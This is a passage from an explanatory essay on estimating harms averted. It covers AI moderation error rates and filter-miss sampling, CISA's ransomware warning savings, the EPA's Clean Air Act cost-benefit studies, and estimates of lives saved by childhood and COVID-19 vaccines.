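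Appeals give a rough idea of the error rate. Users banned by Anthropic filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. That is 10.6% of the bans appealed, compared with about 4% in the second half of 2024. If every overturned ban was a mistake, at least about 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts were banned by mistake. The real number is probably lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But some of them may not bother, and operators of fake accounts may appeal in bulk. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having staff review a random sample of a few thousand bans.

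Prevalence would be the natural measure for AI too. A company could sample the conversations its filters let through, have reviewers label them and publish the share that broke a rule. This would work for common violations but not for extremely rare ones. In the invented example, five dangerous conversations get past the filter among almost 100 million. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one, and reviewers would have to read some 45 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding any.

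Reviewers could instead focus on conversations flagged by a second, more sensitive filter and read a smaller random sample of the rest. They would find more of the dangerous cases, but could still miss some that neither filter flagged. A company can also measure how often the filter misses test requests written by its own staff, though real attackers may write different ones.

### The $9 billion ransomware claim

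A few safeguards come with an estimate of the money they saved. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into an organisation's network, encrypt its data and demand payment to restore it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a programme that warns organisations when intruders are inside their network but have not yet encrypted anything. Its tips come mainly from security researchers and companies. Dave Stern, who led the programme, said in August 2025 that it had sent 4,300 warnings since late 2022, and that CISA estimated the savings at more than $9 billion. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the figure includes disrupted operations, the cost of responding to an attack, and litigation.

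The strength of the claim varies by source. *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, DeGrazia's account of her interview with Stern for the SANS Institute, a security training company, describes the warnings as "potentially preventing" the damage. Someone familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that Stern's work "has saved enterprises many billions". CISA wrote that its first 3,300 warnings had likely saved between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in recovery costs. Recovery is a narrower category than the one behind the $9 billion, which may explain part of the gap, but CISA would have to publish its calculation for anyone to tell.

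A saving of $9 billion from 4,300 warnings is about $2.1 million per warning. IBM's *What’s behind the 51% drop in ransomware attacks?* puts the average cost of a ransomware attack at $4.91 million, citing the company's 2024 report on data breaches. At that average, about 1,830 of the warnings, or 43%, would have had to prevent an attack. That share is conceivable for warnings about intruders who are already inside. But IBM sells security services, and its average may not suit the schools and local governments that CISA warns. If the typical loss were $1 million, the warnings could not have saved $9 billion even if every one had prevented an attack.

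There is some evidence that the warnings work. CISA says they stopped encryption at no fewer than 154 healthcare organisations in 2023, when it sent about 1,200 warnings to all sectors. SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts* reports that "many" of the first 60 or so organisations warned that year stopped the attack before losing data. These reports are more useful than a count of warnings because they describe what happened afterwards. But "many" is not a precise share, and a network that escaped encryption after a warning might have escaped it anyway, because its own staff noticed the intruders or the intruders gave up.

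The formula for harm averted applies here with small changes, starting with the first factor, which becomes the number of warnings sent. The analyst then needs the share of warned organisations that really had intruders preparing an attack, the chance that the attack would have gone ahead without a warning, and the chance that the organisation acted in time. DeGrazia notes that some recipients took CISA's call for a scam, and that the fastest attackers can gain control of a network within about eight or nine minutes of getting in. CISA can warn a victim in less than an hour, but that is too slow in those cases.

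The hardest part to estimate is displacement, because an attacker whom a hospital throws out still has the same tools and can look for another victim. *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, from the US intelligence centre CTIIC, reports that after police in several countries broke up much of the LockBit ransomware network in February 2024, criminals rebranded or switched to other groups' software. Use of one rival, RansomHub, rose by 66% in the second half of the year. If an ejected attacker goes on to hit a different company, the warning saves the first organisation more money than it saves the country, so an estimate of savings can be right for the warned organisations but far too high for the whole economy.

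To confirm the claim, CISA could record for each warning whether the recipient found intruders, whether it removed them, and whether anyone encrypted its data in the following six months. CISA already follows up in a related programme that tells organisations about security holes ransomware groups exploit. It sent 1,754 of these notices in 2023, then scanned the devices again to see whether the owners had fixed the problem, according to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*. A scan can confirm that someone closed the hole, but not that an attacker would have used it. For the early warnings, CISA gives researchers anonymised feedback on what came of their tips, so it must already know some of the outcomes.

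The claim also needs a comparison group. Organisations that ignored a warning are a poor choice because Stern links such scepticism to less mature security, so they would probably have suffered more attacks anyway. Organisations that CISA warned late are a better choice, provided that the delay came from the researcher who sent the tip and had nothing to do with the victim. This comparison would not require anyone to withhold a warning. If 60% of late-warned networks ended up encrypted and 20% of promptly warned ones did (invented figures), CISA could credit prompt warnings with preventing about 40 attacks per 100 networks warned. It could then multiply the number of attacks prevented by a cost suited to each kind of organisation and publish a range.

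Stern's departure from CISA may have created another comparison. He had been the only employee sending the warnings, and he resigned in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to move to another agency or quit. CISA said that the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that the tips depended on researchers' trust in him. If the warnings became less frequent in 2026, researchers may hold tips about intrusions that nobody passed on. They could compare the share of those networks that were later encrypted with the share among organisations that CISA had warned about similar intrusions.

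## Modelling the world without a rule: the Clean Air Act studies

CISA could compare organisations it warned late with those it warned promptly, but a national rule that covers every factory, car and power station leaves no such comparison group. So when Congress asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what the Clean Air Act had achieved, the agency modelled what the country would have been like without it.

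The 1970 act directed the EPA to set national limits for the main air pollutants. States had to plan how to meet them, and new factories had to meet standards based on the best available technology. The act also covered car exhaust. Congress strengthened it in 1977 and 1990.

### The legal duty and its reviewers

Section 812 of the 1990 amendments requires the EPA to report periodically on the act's benefits and costs. Congress asked for best estimates rather than cautious assumptions. Regulators setting a safety limit may sensibly assume that a pollutant is more dangerous than it probably is, but in a study of averted harm the same assumption would overstate the harm the rule prevented.

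The EPA must also consult outside experts, and in 1991 it convened a council of them under its Science Advisory Board. The EPA's 1997 report to Congress lists the Yale economist William Nordhaus among the reviewers, along with scientists from General Motors and Union Carbide, two companies the act regulated.

In August 1997 the White House budget office organised a final review by other agencies, several of which disagreed with the EPA about how much the air would have deteriorated without the act, how to count the deaths it averted, and how to value them. A court deadline was close, so the EPA published the study with the objections unresolved and stated that the findings were its own.

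Section 812 also calls for a new forward-looking study every two years. The EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act* lists two such studies, from 1999 and 2011, and the 1997 study of the years 1970 to 1990.

### From smokestacks to deaths

The 1997 study compares what happened over those twenty years (the "control" version) with a "no-control" version, in which air pollution rules stay as strict as they were in 1970 while the population and the economy keep growing. The EPA estimated the differences between the two in steps, each using the results of the one before.

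The cost estimate began with what businesses had spent on pollution control, as reported mostly in government surveys. To answer them, each company in effect had to estimate how much less it would have spent without the act, so the surveys contain a counterfactual too. That estimate became harder to make as companies replaced old plants with cleaner ones. The total cost came to $523 billion in 1990 dollars.

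An economic model then returned that money to the businesses and households of the no-control world. In the model, that world's economy was about 1% larger by 1990 and generated more electricity. Other models estimated the emissions from the activity in each world. In 1990 the control world emitted 40% less sulphur dioxide and 50% less carbon monoxide than the no-control world. It also emitted 99% less lead, mainly because of the move away from leaded gasoline.

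The EPA then estimated the pollution people breathed. For the real world it used readings from air monitors, and for the no-control world it scaled those readings up by the ratio between the pollution levels modelled for the two worlds. Suppose a monitor in an invented city reads 33 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, and modelled particle levels are 45% lower with the act than without it, the national average the study found. The no-control reading is then 33 ÷ 0.55, or 60 micrograms.

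The EPA assigned everyone the pollution levels at the nearest monitor or, for particles, the levels in their county. Monitors are usually in more polluted places, so this probably overstates the benefit for people who live far from one. For most pollutants, a quarter or more of the population lived over 50 kilometres from a monitor. Leaving these people out would have cut the estimated health benefits by a similar share, but would also have assumed that they gained nothing from cleaner air.

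To estimate deaths from dirtier air, the EPA relied on a 1995 study by Pope and colleagues, which followed people in 50 places from 1982 to 1989 and compared death rates in places with more and less fine-particle pollution. Fine particles are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Suppose 10,000 adults die each year in the invented city and each extra microgram raises deaths by 0.5%. The air without controls is 27 micrograms dirtier, so the act averted 10,000 × 0.005 × 27, or 1,350 deaths a year.

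The EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* estimates that, without controls, 205,000 more people nationwide would have died prematurely in 1990, with a range of 166,000 to 252,000. Particles would have caused about 184,000 of these deaths and lead about 22,000. It also estimates that controls prevented 674,000 cases of chronic bronchitis that year and the loss of 10.4 million IQ points among children exposed to lead.

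In the last step, the EPA gave each kind of harm a price, such as $260,000 for a case of chronic bronchitis and $4.8 million for a death, and added up the value of the harms avoided over all twenty years. The benefits came to $22.2 trillion, with a range of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion.

The 2011 study estimated what the 1990 amendments would add by 2020. According to the EPA's summary, the amendments' benefits in that year would be more than 30 times their costs, with a low estimate of about three times and a high estimate of 90 times.

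| | 1970–1990 study | 1990–2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | All controls added after 1970 | Programmes under the 1990 amendments |
| Early deaths averted | 205,000 in 1990 | More than 230,000 in 2020 |
| Benefits | $22.2 trillion over twenty years | Almost $2 trillion in 2020 |
| Costs | $523 billion over twenty years | $65 billion in 2020 |
| Share of benefits from particle deaths | 75% | About 85% |

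The figures for 2020 are forecasts made in 2011, so the EPA had to model the world with the amendments as well as the world without them. KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that, by the agency's estimates, cutting fine particles has saved more than 230,000 lives a year in recent years. That number matches the 2011 forecast, which seems to have since been treated as a record of lives saved.

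### The frozen baseline

The 1997 study assumes that, without the act, no state, city or company would have added any pollution controls after 1970. The EPA itself called this "an obvious oversimplification". Some states, most notably California, required controls as strict as the federal ones or stricter. In the pool fence example, this would mean assuming that no family would have built a fence until the town required it.

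In an invented example, emissions fall from 100 to 40 in the twenty years after a law passes. The credit the law deserves depends on what emissions would have been without it.

| Emissions without the law | Level after 20 years | Reduction credited to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 1% a year | 122 | 82 |
| Stay the same | 100 | 60 |
| Fall 2% a year | 67 | 27 |
| Fall 4.5% a year | 40 | 0 |

The measured emissions are the same in every row. A frozen baseline usually means the second row, but the EPA held the controls constant and let emissions change, so for some pollutants its baseline is closer to the first. For nitrogen oxides, most of the reduction the EPA found was an increase in emissions that did not occur.

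The EPA gave two reasons for assuming that states would have done nothing without the act. It argued that any guess at what they would have done would be too speculative, and that if they would have matched the federal rules exactly, the act's costs and benefits would both be zero and the study would be pointless. The first reason is weak, because the EPA's assumption is also a guess, and one unlikely to be right.

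The better defence is that the study measures the effect of all pollution control after 1970, including what states, cities and companies did, and leaves the federal share for others to work out. This makes the baseline less objectionable, but it also means the result is not an estimate of what the Clean Air Act did. The 205,000 figure estimates how many more people would have died in 1990 if Americans had done nothing new about air pollution after 1970. A headline that says the act saved 205,000 people that year credits it with the effect of all these controls.

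The federal share was probably still large. A state acting alone might have tolerated dirty air to attract industry, and it could not have controlled the fine particles that blew in from neighbouring states.

The EPA's summary of the study explains the size of the benefits by describing how bad the air would have been without controls. Seven American metropolitan areas would have had more particles in the air than Bangkok, six more than Bombay, and one more than Delhi. These comparisons are also a reason to doubt the baseline. People in a rich country whose cities were becoming as dirty as Delhi would probably have demanded controls from their state or city, or moved away. The study assumes that neither would have happened, and that factories would also have stayed where they were.

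The published range of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion reflects only uncertainty about health effects and money values, which the EPA considered the two least certain steps. It leaves out uncertainty about emissions and the baseline because the agency lacked the resources to rerun its economic, emissions and air quality models under other assumptions.

It is much easier to tell whether the controls were worth their cost than how many deaths they averted. If the invented 2% decline applied to the real study, the credit would fall from 60 to 27, or by 55%. Cutting the benefits by 55% would leave about $10 trillion, still about 19 times the $523 billion cost, even with none of the costs removed. The controls would break even if they deserved credit for only 2.4% of the central estimate of benefits, or 9% of the lowest one. The same 55% cut would lower the number of deaths averted in 1990 from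 205,000 to about 92,000. Someone defending the act could therefore accept a much harsher baseline and still show that the controls were worth their cost, but could no longer claim 205,000 deaths averted.

### The price of a life

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. It is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks, not on an EPA decision about what a particular person is worth.

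The EPA based its $4.8 million figure on 26 studies, whose estimates ran from $0.6 million to $13.5 million. Five used surveys of what people would pay, and the other 21 measured how much extra employers pay for dangerous jobs.

The outside council raised a problem with this. The workers in the job studies could expect to live about 35 more years, while the people whom particles kill are mostly old and lose about 14 years on average. The council asked the EPA to show a second result that valued each year of life instead of each life. The agency valued a year at $293,000, which is $4.8 million spread over 35 years at 5% interest. At the same interest rate, 14 years are worth about $2.9 million. In the second result, total benefits were $14.3 trillion instead of $22.2 trillion.

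The EPA published both totals but kept the higher one as its main result. It thought the simplifications behind the yearly value made it less reliable, and it worried that the method might justify giving less protection to people who are old or ill. That worry is about fairness and the council's point was about what people lose when they die early, so a reader may agree with both. This is a good reason to publish both figures. Using the yearly value lowers the total by about a third but doesn't change the number of deaths, so anyone who distrusts putting a price on life can use the count of deaths.

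### Dependence on fine particles

Avoided deaths from particles account for three-quarters of the first study's benefits and about 85% of the second's. If Pope and colleagues were badly wrong, most of the total would be wrong too.

People in dirtier cities may also have different diets, exercise habits or climates, and a study can't adjust for everything. Some of the deaths that Pope and colleagues linked to the air of the early 1980s may have been caused by the dirtier air of earlier decades, which would make each microgram look more dangerous than it is. But people who moved between cities during the study blurred the difference between clean and dirty places, which makes particles look safer than they are. A separate six-city study by Dockery and colleagues found a larger effect than Pope's.

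The EPA admitted that correlation does not prove causation. When it wrote the report, 19 of the 21 members of a scientific advisory committee supported a new standard for fine particles, but noted that nobody had clearly established how the particles kill.

In both studies, the estimated benefits exceed the costs even without the disputed particle deaths. Removing every particle death from the first study leaves about $5.6 trillion in benefits. Removing chronic bronchitis as well leaves about $2.2 trillion, mostly from reducing lead, which is still four times the cost. In the second study, the 15% of benefits that don't depend on particle deaths come to a little under $300 billion, against $65 billion in costs.

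But the act as a whole can pass this test even if some of its rules fail. The study doesn't show whether any individual rule passes, because companies reported their spending in a form that the EPA could not divide among the rules. Most of the value came from cutting lead and particles, so a costly rule that cut neither might not have paid for itself.

### Comparing places instead

Researchers can also observe part of the baseline, because since 1977 the act has treated areas that meet the national limits differently from areas that miss them. In areas that miss them, for example, a company needs a permit to build a major new source of pollution. Two similar counties, one just inside the limit and one just outside, therefore face different rules in the same years.

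Suppose that over ten years (the numbers are invented) particles fall from 31 to 21 micrograms in the stricter county and from 29 to 25 in the other. The second county's fall shows that about 4 of the stricter county's 10-microgram reduction would have happened anyway, which leaves about 6 due to the stricter rules. Using a baseline fixed at the starting level would attribute all 10 to them. Comparing changes in death rates in the same way tests the link between particles and deaths without depending on Pope's cities.

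The comparison between counties can err in either direction. A company may build its new plant in the laxer county, and this displacement worsens the air there and makes the rules look more effective than they were. Wind makes them look less effective, because it carries cleaner air from the stricter county into the laxer one and narrows the difference between them. Rules on car exhausts and leaded gasoline cover both counties, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect. It can therefore show what the stricter local rules added, but it can't replace the EPA's estimate for the act as a whole.

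### Leaving out the dollar values

The studies showed benefits far above costs, but in January 2026, after a change of government, the EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. KIOS reports that the decision came with a rule that weakened pollution limits for power-plant turbines.

The agency cited uncertainty. In its notice, quoted in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, it objected that earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision" and said that the effects have become less certain as emissions have fallen. The EPA says it still considers the health effects, will keep estimating emissions, and may return to dollar values once it trusts the modelling. It continues to estimate the rules' costs to industry in dollars.

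Some of this criticism is fair. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) recalls that the Biden administration said its proposed limit on fine particles would prevent "up to" 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and return "as much as" $77 for every dollar spent. Those are the best cases, and a reader who saw only them would not know how low the estimates went. The point about cleaner air is also partly fair. The 1997 study assumed that each microgram does the same damage at any level of pollution, and a study of dirtier decades is a weaker guide to the effect of cleaning air that is already fairly clean.

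A wider range would deal with all of these problems. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, told Hirji that the agency could publish one, as it had before. Costs are uncertain too. In 1997 the EPA said it could not verify the survey answers behind its cost figures, but it still published a total. Richard Revesz, an environmental law professor at New York University, told KIOS that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. An official comparing $100 million in costs with a paragraph about asthma that gives no dollar figure may in practice treat the benefits as zero. That figure is almost certainly wrong, and it implies more precision than any estimate the agency has withdrawn.

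The change is also hard to reconcile with the government's own instructions. McCabe (2026), in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, traces the practice to a 1981 order in which President Reagan told agencies to regulate only where benefits outweigh costs. Under a 1993 order by President Clinton, still in force, agencies must assess both and quantify them as far as they usefully can. McCabe helped to write air pollution rules at the EPA under Obama, so she is defending her own work. The EPA could answer that it no longer finds the benefit figures useful, but it would then have to explain why it still finds the cost figures useful.

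Other researchers have continued to estimate the benefits. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the government's standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from added air pollution. Repeal would reverse the problem that the EPA faced in 1997. Air monitors would record pollution without the standards, so analysts could check their predictions of it, but nobody could observe what pollution would have been with the standards.

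## Estimating lives saved by vaccination

The EPA had to model how dirty American air would have become without controls. Researchers who estimate what vaccines have prevented start with more evidence, because the diseases killed people before the vaccines existed and still infect unvaccinated people.

In 1974 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a programme to bring childhood vaccines to every country. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a Lancet study marking the programme's fiftieth anniversary, estimated that vaccination against 14 diseases had averted 154 million deaths, 101 million of them among infants under a year old. Measles vaccine accounted for 93.7 million of the deaths averted, or about 61%, and tetanus vaccine for another 27.9 million. The study attributed 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality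 since 1974 to vaccines.

### A million births

To see how such estimates work, suppose a country has 1,000,000 births, 95% of the children would catch measles without a vaccine, and 1% of infections are fatal. Without the vaccine, 950,000 children would catch measles and 9,500 would die. If 85% of the children get the vaccine and it works in 95% of them, it protects 80.75% of all the children. It therefore averts 9,500 × 0.8075, or about 7,670 deaths, and about 1,830 children still die.

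If the fatality rate is 0.5% instead of 1%, the vaccine averts about 3,835 deaths, half as many. The estimate depends on the other inputs in the same way, but researchers know them better. Almost every child caught measles before the vaccine existed, and health services count the doses they give. Fatality varies much more from place to place. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts it at one to three deaths per 1,000 infected children, according to IBTimes AU's *US Measles Cases Surpass 5,000 for First Time Since 1991* (2026). At those rates, the same doses would avert between 770 and 2,300 deaths.

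The fatality rate of measles also changes over time. UA.News' *WHO reports historically low global measles mortality* gives WHO's estimates of 38 million infections and 770,000 deaths in 2000, and nearly 10 million infections and 72,000 deaths in 2025. About 2% of infections were fatal in 2000 and about 0.7% in 2025. Some of the drop may be due to a change in which countries have outbreaks, but Shattock and colleagues say that factors other than vaccines have also made measles less deadly. An analyst who applied the 2000 fatality rate to later years would credit the vaccine with lives that better nutrition or medical care had saved.

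The calculation for the million births leaves out the vaccine's effect on unprotected children. It assumes that 95% of them still catch measles, although they now meet fewer infected children. If only 40% (another invented figure) of the 192,500 unprotected children caught it, 770 would die instead of 1,830, and the vaccine would avert about 8,730 deaths.

A transmission model calculates that 40% instead of assuming it. The model divides a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, people who are infectious and people who are immune. In each small time step, it calculates new infections from the number of infectious people and how many of the people they meet can still catch the disease. Suppose one case would infect 12 others in a population with no immunity. If 80% of the population is immune, the same case infects 2.4 people on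 average and the outbreak grows, but if 95% is immune, it infects 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. Modellers run the model once with the doses people received and once with none, and the difference in deaths is the estimate of harm averted.

Tetanus doesn't need a model of this kind. People catch it from the environment, not from each other, so the vaccine protects only the person who gets it or a newborn whose mother was vaccinated.

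### Combining 22 models

Shattock and colleagues used 22 models of three types. For measles and polio, they ran transmission models for all 194 WHO member states over the full fifty years. For several other diseases, including hepatitis B and rotavirus, they started from models that covered at most 110 countries and only the years since 2000. They estimated results for the missing countries from social and economic data, and for the missing years from the relationship between people vaccinated and deaths averted.

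For diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and tuberculosis, they worked backward from estimates of the deaths that occurred. The simplest version of this method can be shown with an example. Suppose 200 people died of a disease in a country where vaccines protected 80% of the population. All 200 deaths came from the unprotected 20%, so 1,000 people would have died without vaccines, and vaccines averted 800 deaths. If the actual share protected was 85%, the 200 deaths came from 15% of the population. In that case, about 1,330 people would have died without vaccines, and vaccines averted about 1,130 deaths. When coverage is high, a small error in the share protected makes a large difference to the estimate.

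The extrapolation to missing countries and years has little effect on the total, although it looks like the weakest step. Measles and polio together account for 62% of the 154 million deaths averted, and tetanus, whooping cough and tuberculosis for another 34%. Errors in the measles models would change the total far more than errors anywhere else.

### A world without vaccines

The study's baseline is a world in which nobody received any of these vaccines after 1974, so the 154 million includes deaths that vaccination would almost certainly have averted without WHO's programme. Some rich countries, for example, were already vaccinating children by then and would almost certainly have continued. The programme's own share is probably largest in poorer countries. Worldwide, fewer than 5% of children were getting a full course of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough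 in 1974, compared with 84% now, but nobody knows how much of that increase governments would have managed without WHO.

Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports WHO's estimate that measles vaccination has saved more than 60 million lives since 2000. The baseline for this estimate must be a world with no measles vaccination, in which about 2.4 million more people would have died each year, rather than the situation in 2000. If deaths had stayed at their 2000 level of 770,000 a year for 25 years, the total would have been about 19 million, so improvements since 2000 could hardly have saved 60 million lives. The estimate is a reasonable measure of what the vaccine does, but it doesn't measure what the vaccination campaigns since 2000 have added.

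Shattock and colleagues don't give a usable range for their estimate of 154 million lives saved. Their software produced intervals, but they warn that the widths were arbitrary and should not be treated as bounds on the result. They also treated population and coverage figures as exact, because the sources don't publish margins of error.

Earlier studies did publish ranges. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* (Li, Mukandavire and colleagues, 2021) estimated that vaccination averted 37 million deaths in 98 poorer countries between 2000 and 2019, with a range of 30 to 48 million. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* (Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues, 2021) gave 50 million for the same diseases and years, with a range of 41 to 62 million. Part of the difference comes from the 14 extra countries. The second study also credits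 each death averted to the year of vaccination, so a baby vaccinated against hepatitis B in 2015 counts towards the total even if the vaccine prevents a death from liver disease in 2060. If the fifty-year study were proportionally as uncertain as the first of these two, its range would be about 125 million to 200 million.

The total leaves out several vaccines. The eradication of smallpox, which WHO declared in 1980, adds nothing because the baseline treats the disease as already gone. The researchers also excluded vaccines against COVID-19, influenza and human papillomavirus (which causes cervical cancer), as well as deaths that vaccines given before 2024 will prevent later. They call the result a "minimum conservative estimate", which is a fair description of what vaccines as a whole have achieved. For the 14 diseases it covers, however, the figure could be too high if the fatality rate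 used for measles is too high.

WHO funded the study and employs several of its authors, so it was in effect assessing its own programme. The researchers published their data and code, which lets outsiders change an assumption and rerun the calculation.

### Two estimates for COVID-19 vaccines

The estimates for COVID-19 vaccines differ much more. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that the vaccines averted between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, estimated about 2.5 million over almost four years. The version they published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 has the same central figure.

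| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2020 to December 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million, or 19.8 million using excess deaths | 2.5 million, of which 1.1 million by November 2021 |
| Published range | 13.7–15.9 million, or 19.1–20.4 million | 1.4–4.0 million |
| Method | Transmission models for 185 countries and territories, without China | Multiplication by age group for the whole world |
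| Infections without vaccines | The model calculates them | 20% of vaccinated people by November 2021, and everyone after that |
| Protection of unvaccinated people | Included | Not included |

Watson and colleagues fitted a model to each country's deaths to estimate how fast the virus had spread over time, then ran the model again without vaccines. They did this once with officially reported COVID-19 deaths and once with *excess deaths*, which are deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Many countries miss COVID-19 deaths in their official counts, so using excess deaths gives a higher estimate of lives saved.

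Ioannidis and colleagues did a calculation much like the one for the million births for each of eight groups. One group was the roughly 469 million people over 70 living outside care homes. The researchers assumed that 46% of them were vaccinated before ever catching the virus, that 20% of those would otherwise have caught it by November 2021, that 1.8% of those infections would have been fatal, and that the vaccine prevented 75% of the deaths. Multiplying these gives about 580,000 deaths averted, close to the 544,000 in their published table.

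The disagreement is larger than the headline figures show, because those figures cover different periods. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccination averted 1.1 million deaths before the Omicron variant took over at the end of 2021, a period that nearly matches Watson and colleagues' year. The lower of Watson and colleagues' two figures is 13 times as high.

In a medical magazine article reproduced in EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025), Ioannidis said that researchers in 2021 had overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, had underestimated how much it would wane, and had less credible estimates of how often infections were fatal. His paper's figures show how much each assumption matters.

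**Prior infection.** Ioannidis and colleagues used an estimate that 44% of the world's population had been infected by mid-November 2021, and they assumed that vaccinating people after an infection saved a fifth as many lives as vaccinating them before one. If prior infection had made no difference, their estimate of lives saved in the first year would rise from 1.1 million to only 1.7 million.

**Waning protection.** They assumed that vaccines prevented 75% of deaths before Omicron and 50% afterwards, to allow for waning protection and weaker vaccines. But under their other assumptions, even a vaccine that was 100% effective against death would have averted only about 1.5 million deaths in the first year. Waning matters more for their estimate of the later years.

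Under the fatality rates in their paper, infecting everyone on Earth once before Omicron would have killed about 14.8 million people. Even using official death counts and leaving out China, Watson and colleagues estimate that 18.1 million people would have died in a single year without vaccines. Their model must therefore have a higher fatality rate, many repeat infections, or both. Fatality in the model also rises when hospitals are full.

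Assuming a higher infection fatality rate raises this kind of estimate in two ways. First, it means fewer people have already had the virus, so more can still catch it in the scenario without vaccines. If a country has recorded 1,000 deaths, for example, a rate of 0.4% means 250,000 people have had the virus, while a rate of 0.2% means 500,000 have. Second, each infection is more likely to be fatal.

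Watson and colleagues assumed that without vaccines the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread. But many countries lifted restrictions because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept some of those restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. The researchers acknowledge this and say they made no adjustment because nobody could predict the response. Their baseline therefore probably includes too many deaths, though it also leaves out the harm that longer restrictions would have done. Ioannidis and colleagues' 20% is a rough assumption too, and doubling it would double their first-year estimate to 2.2 million.

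These differences don't cancel out. Even if all five of Ioannidis and colleagues' uncertain inputs were at the most favourable end of their ranges, the first-year total would be about 4.6 million lives saved, while Watson and colleagues' lowest published figure is 13.7 million. Both published ranges are too narrow. Watson and colleagues' range leaves out uncertainty about the baseline, and Ioannidis and colleagues' range comes from changing one input at a time.

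Part of the dispute is about how many people the virus had already killed. Ioannidis and colleagues' fatality rates imply about 6.5 million deaths by late 2021 if 44% of the world had been infected. That is close to the official count of about 5.5 million, but Watson and colleagues' model uses an estimate of 18 million excess deaths. If that estimate is right, Ioannidis and colleagues' rates are much too low, unless many more people had caught the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues reply that global estimates of excess deaths are extremely uncertain, and Watson and colleagues also warn that these may be too high or too low in many countries.

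Other studies suggest that the first-year figure of 1.1 million is too low. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccines averted more than 1.5 million deaths in only 12 countries by mid-November 2021. A working paper described in CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* used death rates from all causes in 141 countries to estimate that vaccines averted 2.4 million deaths by August 2021. Both results are far below 14 million, although the second stops before the end of the 2021 Delta wave. A first-year total of several million seems most likely.

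Both sides agree that the vaccines saved a very large number of lives. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccines averted one death for every 5,400 doses and caused roughly one death for every hundred they averted. The smaller estimate matters more for decisions about young people. In it, about 90% of the deaths averted were among people aged 60 or over, and only about 2,100 were among people under 30. If people under 30 received a sixth of all doses, as the researchers assume, vaccinating them averted about one death per million doses.

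The years of life gained per death averted also vary between vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that each death averted by COVID-19 vaccination added about 6 years of life, since the virus mostly killed people who were old or ill. Shattock and colleagues' figure for childhood vaccines is 58 years.

### Why the childhood figures are better supported

Before the measles vaccine, nearly every child caught the disease, and countries with good records counted the deaths. In those countries, researchers can base much of their estimate of deaths without vaccination on these records, as long as they allow for better medical care since then. They also don't have to guess what governments would have done without a vaccine, because countries had lived with measles for generations without closing their schools for months. COVID-19 was new, and there is hardly any data from periods with neither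 restrictions nor vaccines.

The evidence on how well the vaccines work is also stronger for measles than for COVID-19. Decades of trials and use show that one dose of measles vaccine is about 93% effective at preventing infection and two doses about 97%. The original COVID-19 vaccine trials recorded too few deaths to measure protection against death precisely, so researchers had to compare people who chose vaccination with people who didn't. Those who choose it are often already healthier.

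Comparing places with different vaccination coverage is another way to check an estimate. According to Africanews, 69% of children in low-income countries got a first dose of measles vaccine in 2025, compared with 93% in high-income countries. The African region has 16% of the world's people and almost 40% of its measles deaths. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between towns with and without pool fences, because poor countries also have fewer hospitals and more malnourished children. A comparison within one country is more convincing. In the United States, where vaccinated and unvaccinated children live under the same health system, the vast majority of measles cases are in unvaccinated people, according to KSL's *Tracking measles cases in the United States* (2026).

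The evidence is weakest where measles kills most. Watson and colleagues cite a WHO estimate that 40% of all deaths worldwide in 2020 went unregistered, so for many poor countries even the number of measles deaths comes from a model. The claim that measles vaccine has averted tens of millions of deaths is well supported, but 93.7 million is much more precise than the evidence allows.

### Measles outbreaks as a test

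Researchers can check the no-vaccine baseline against what happens where vaccination coverage falls. Measles should return in those places if vaccines had been holding it back, whereas the fall would make little difference if measles had declined because of better hygiene or nutrition.

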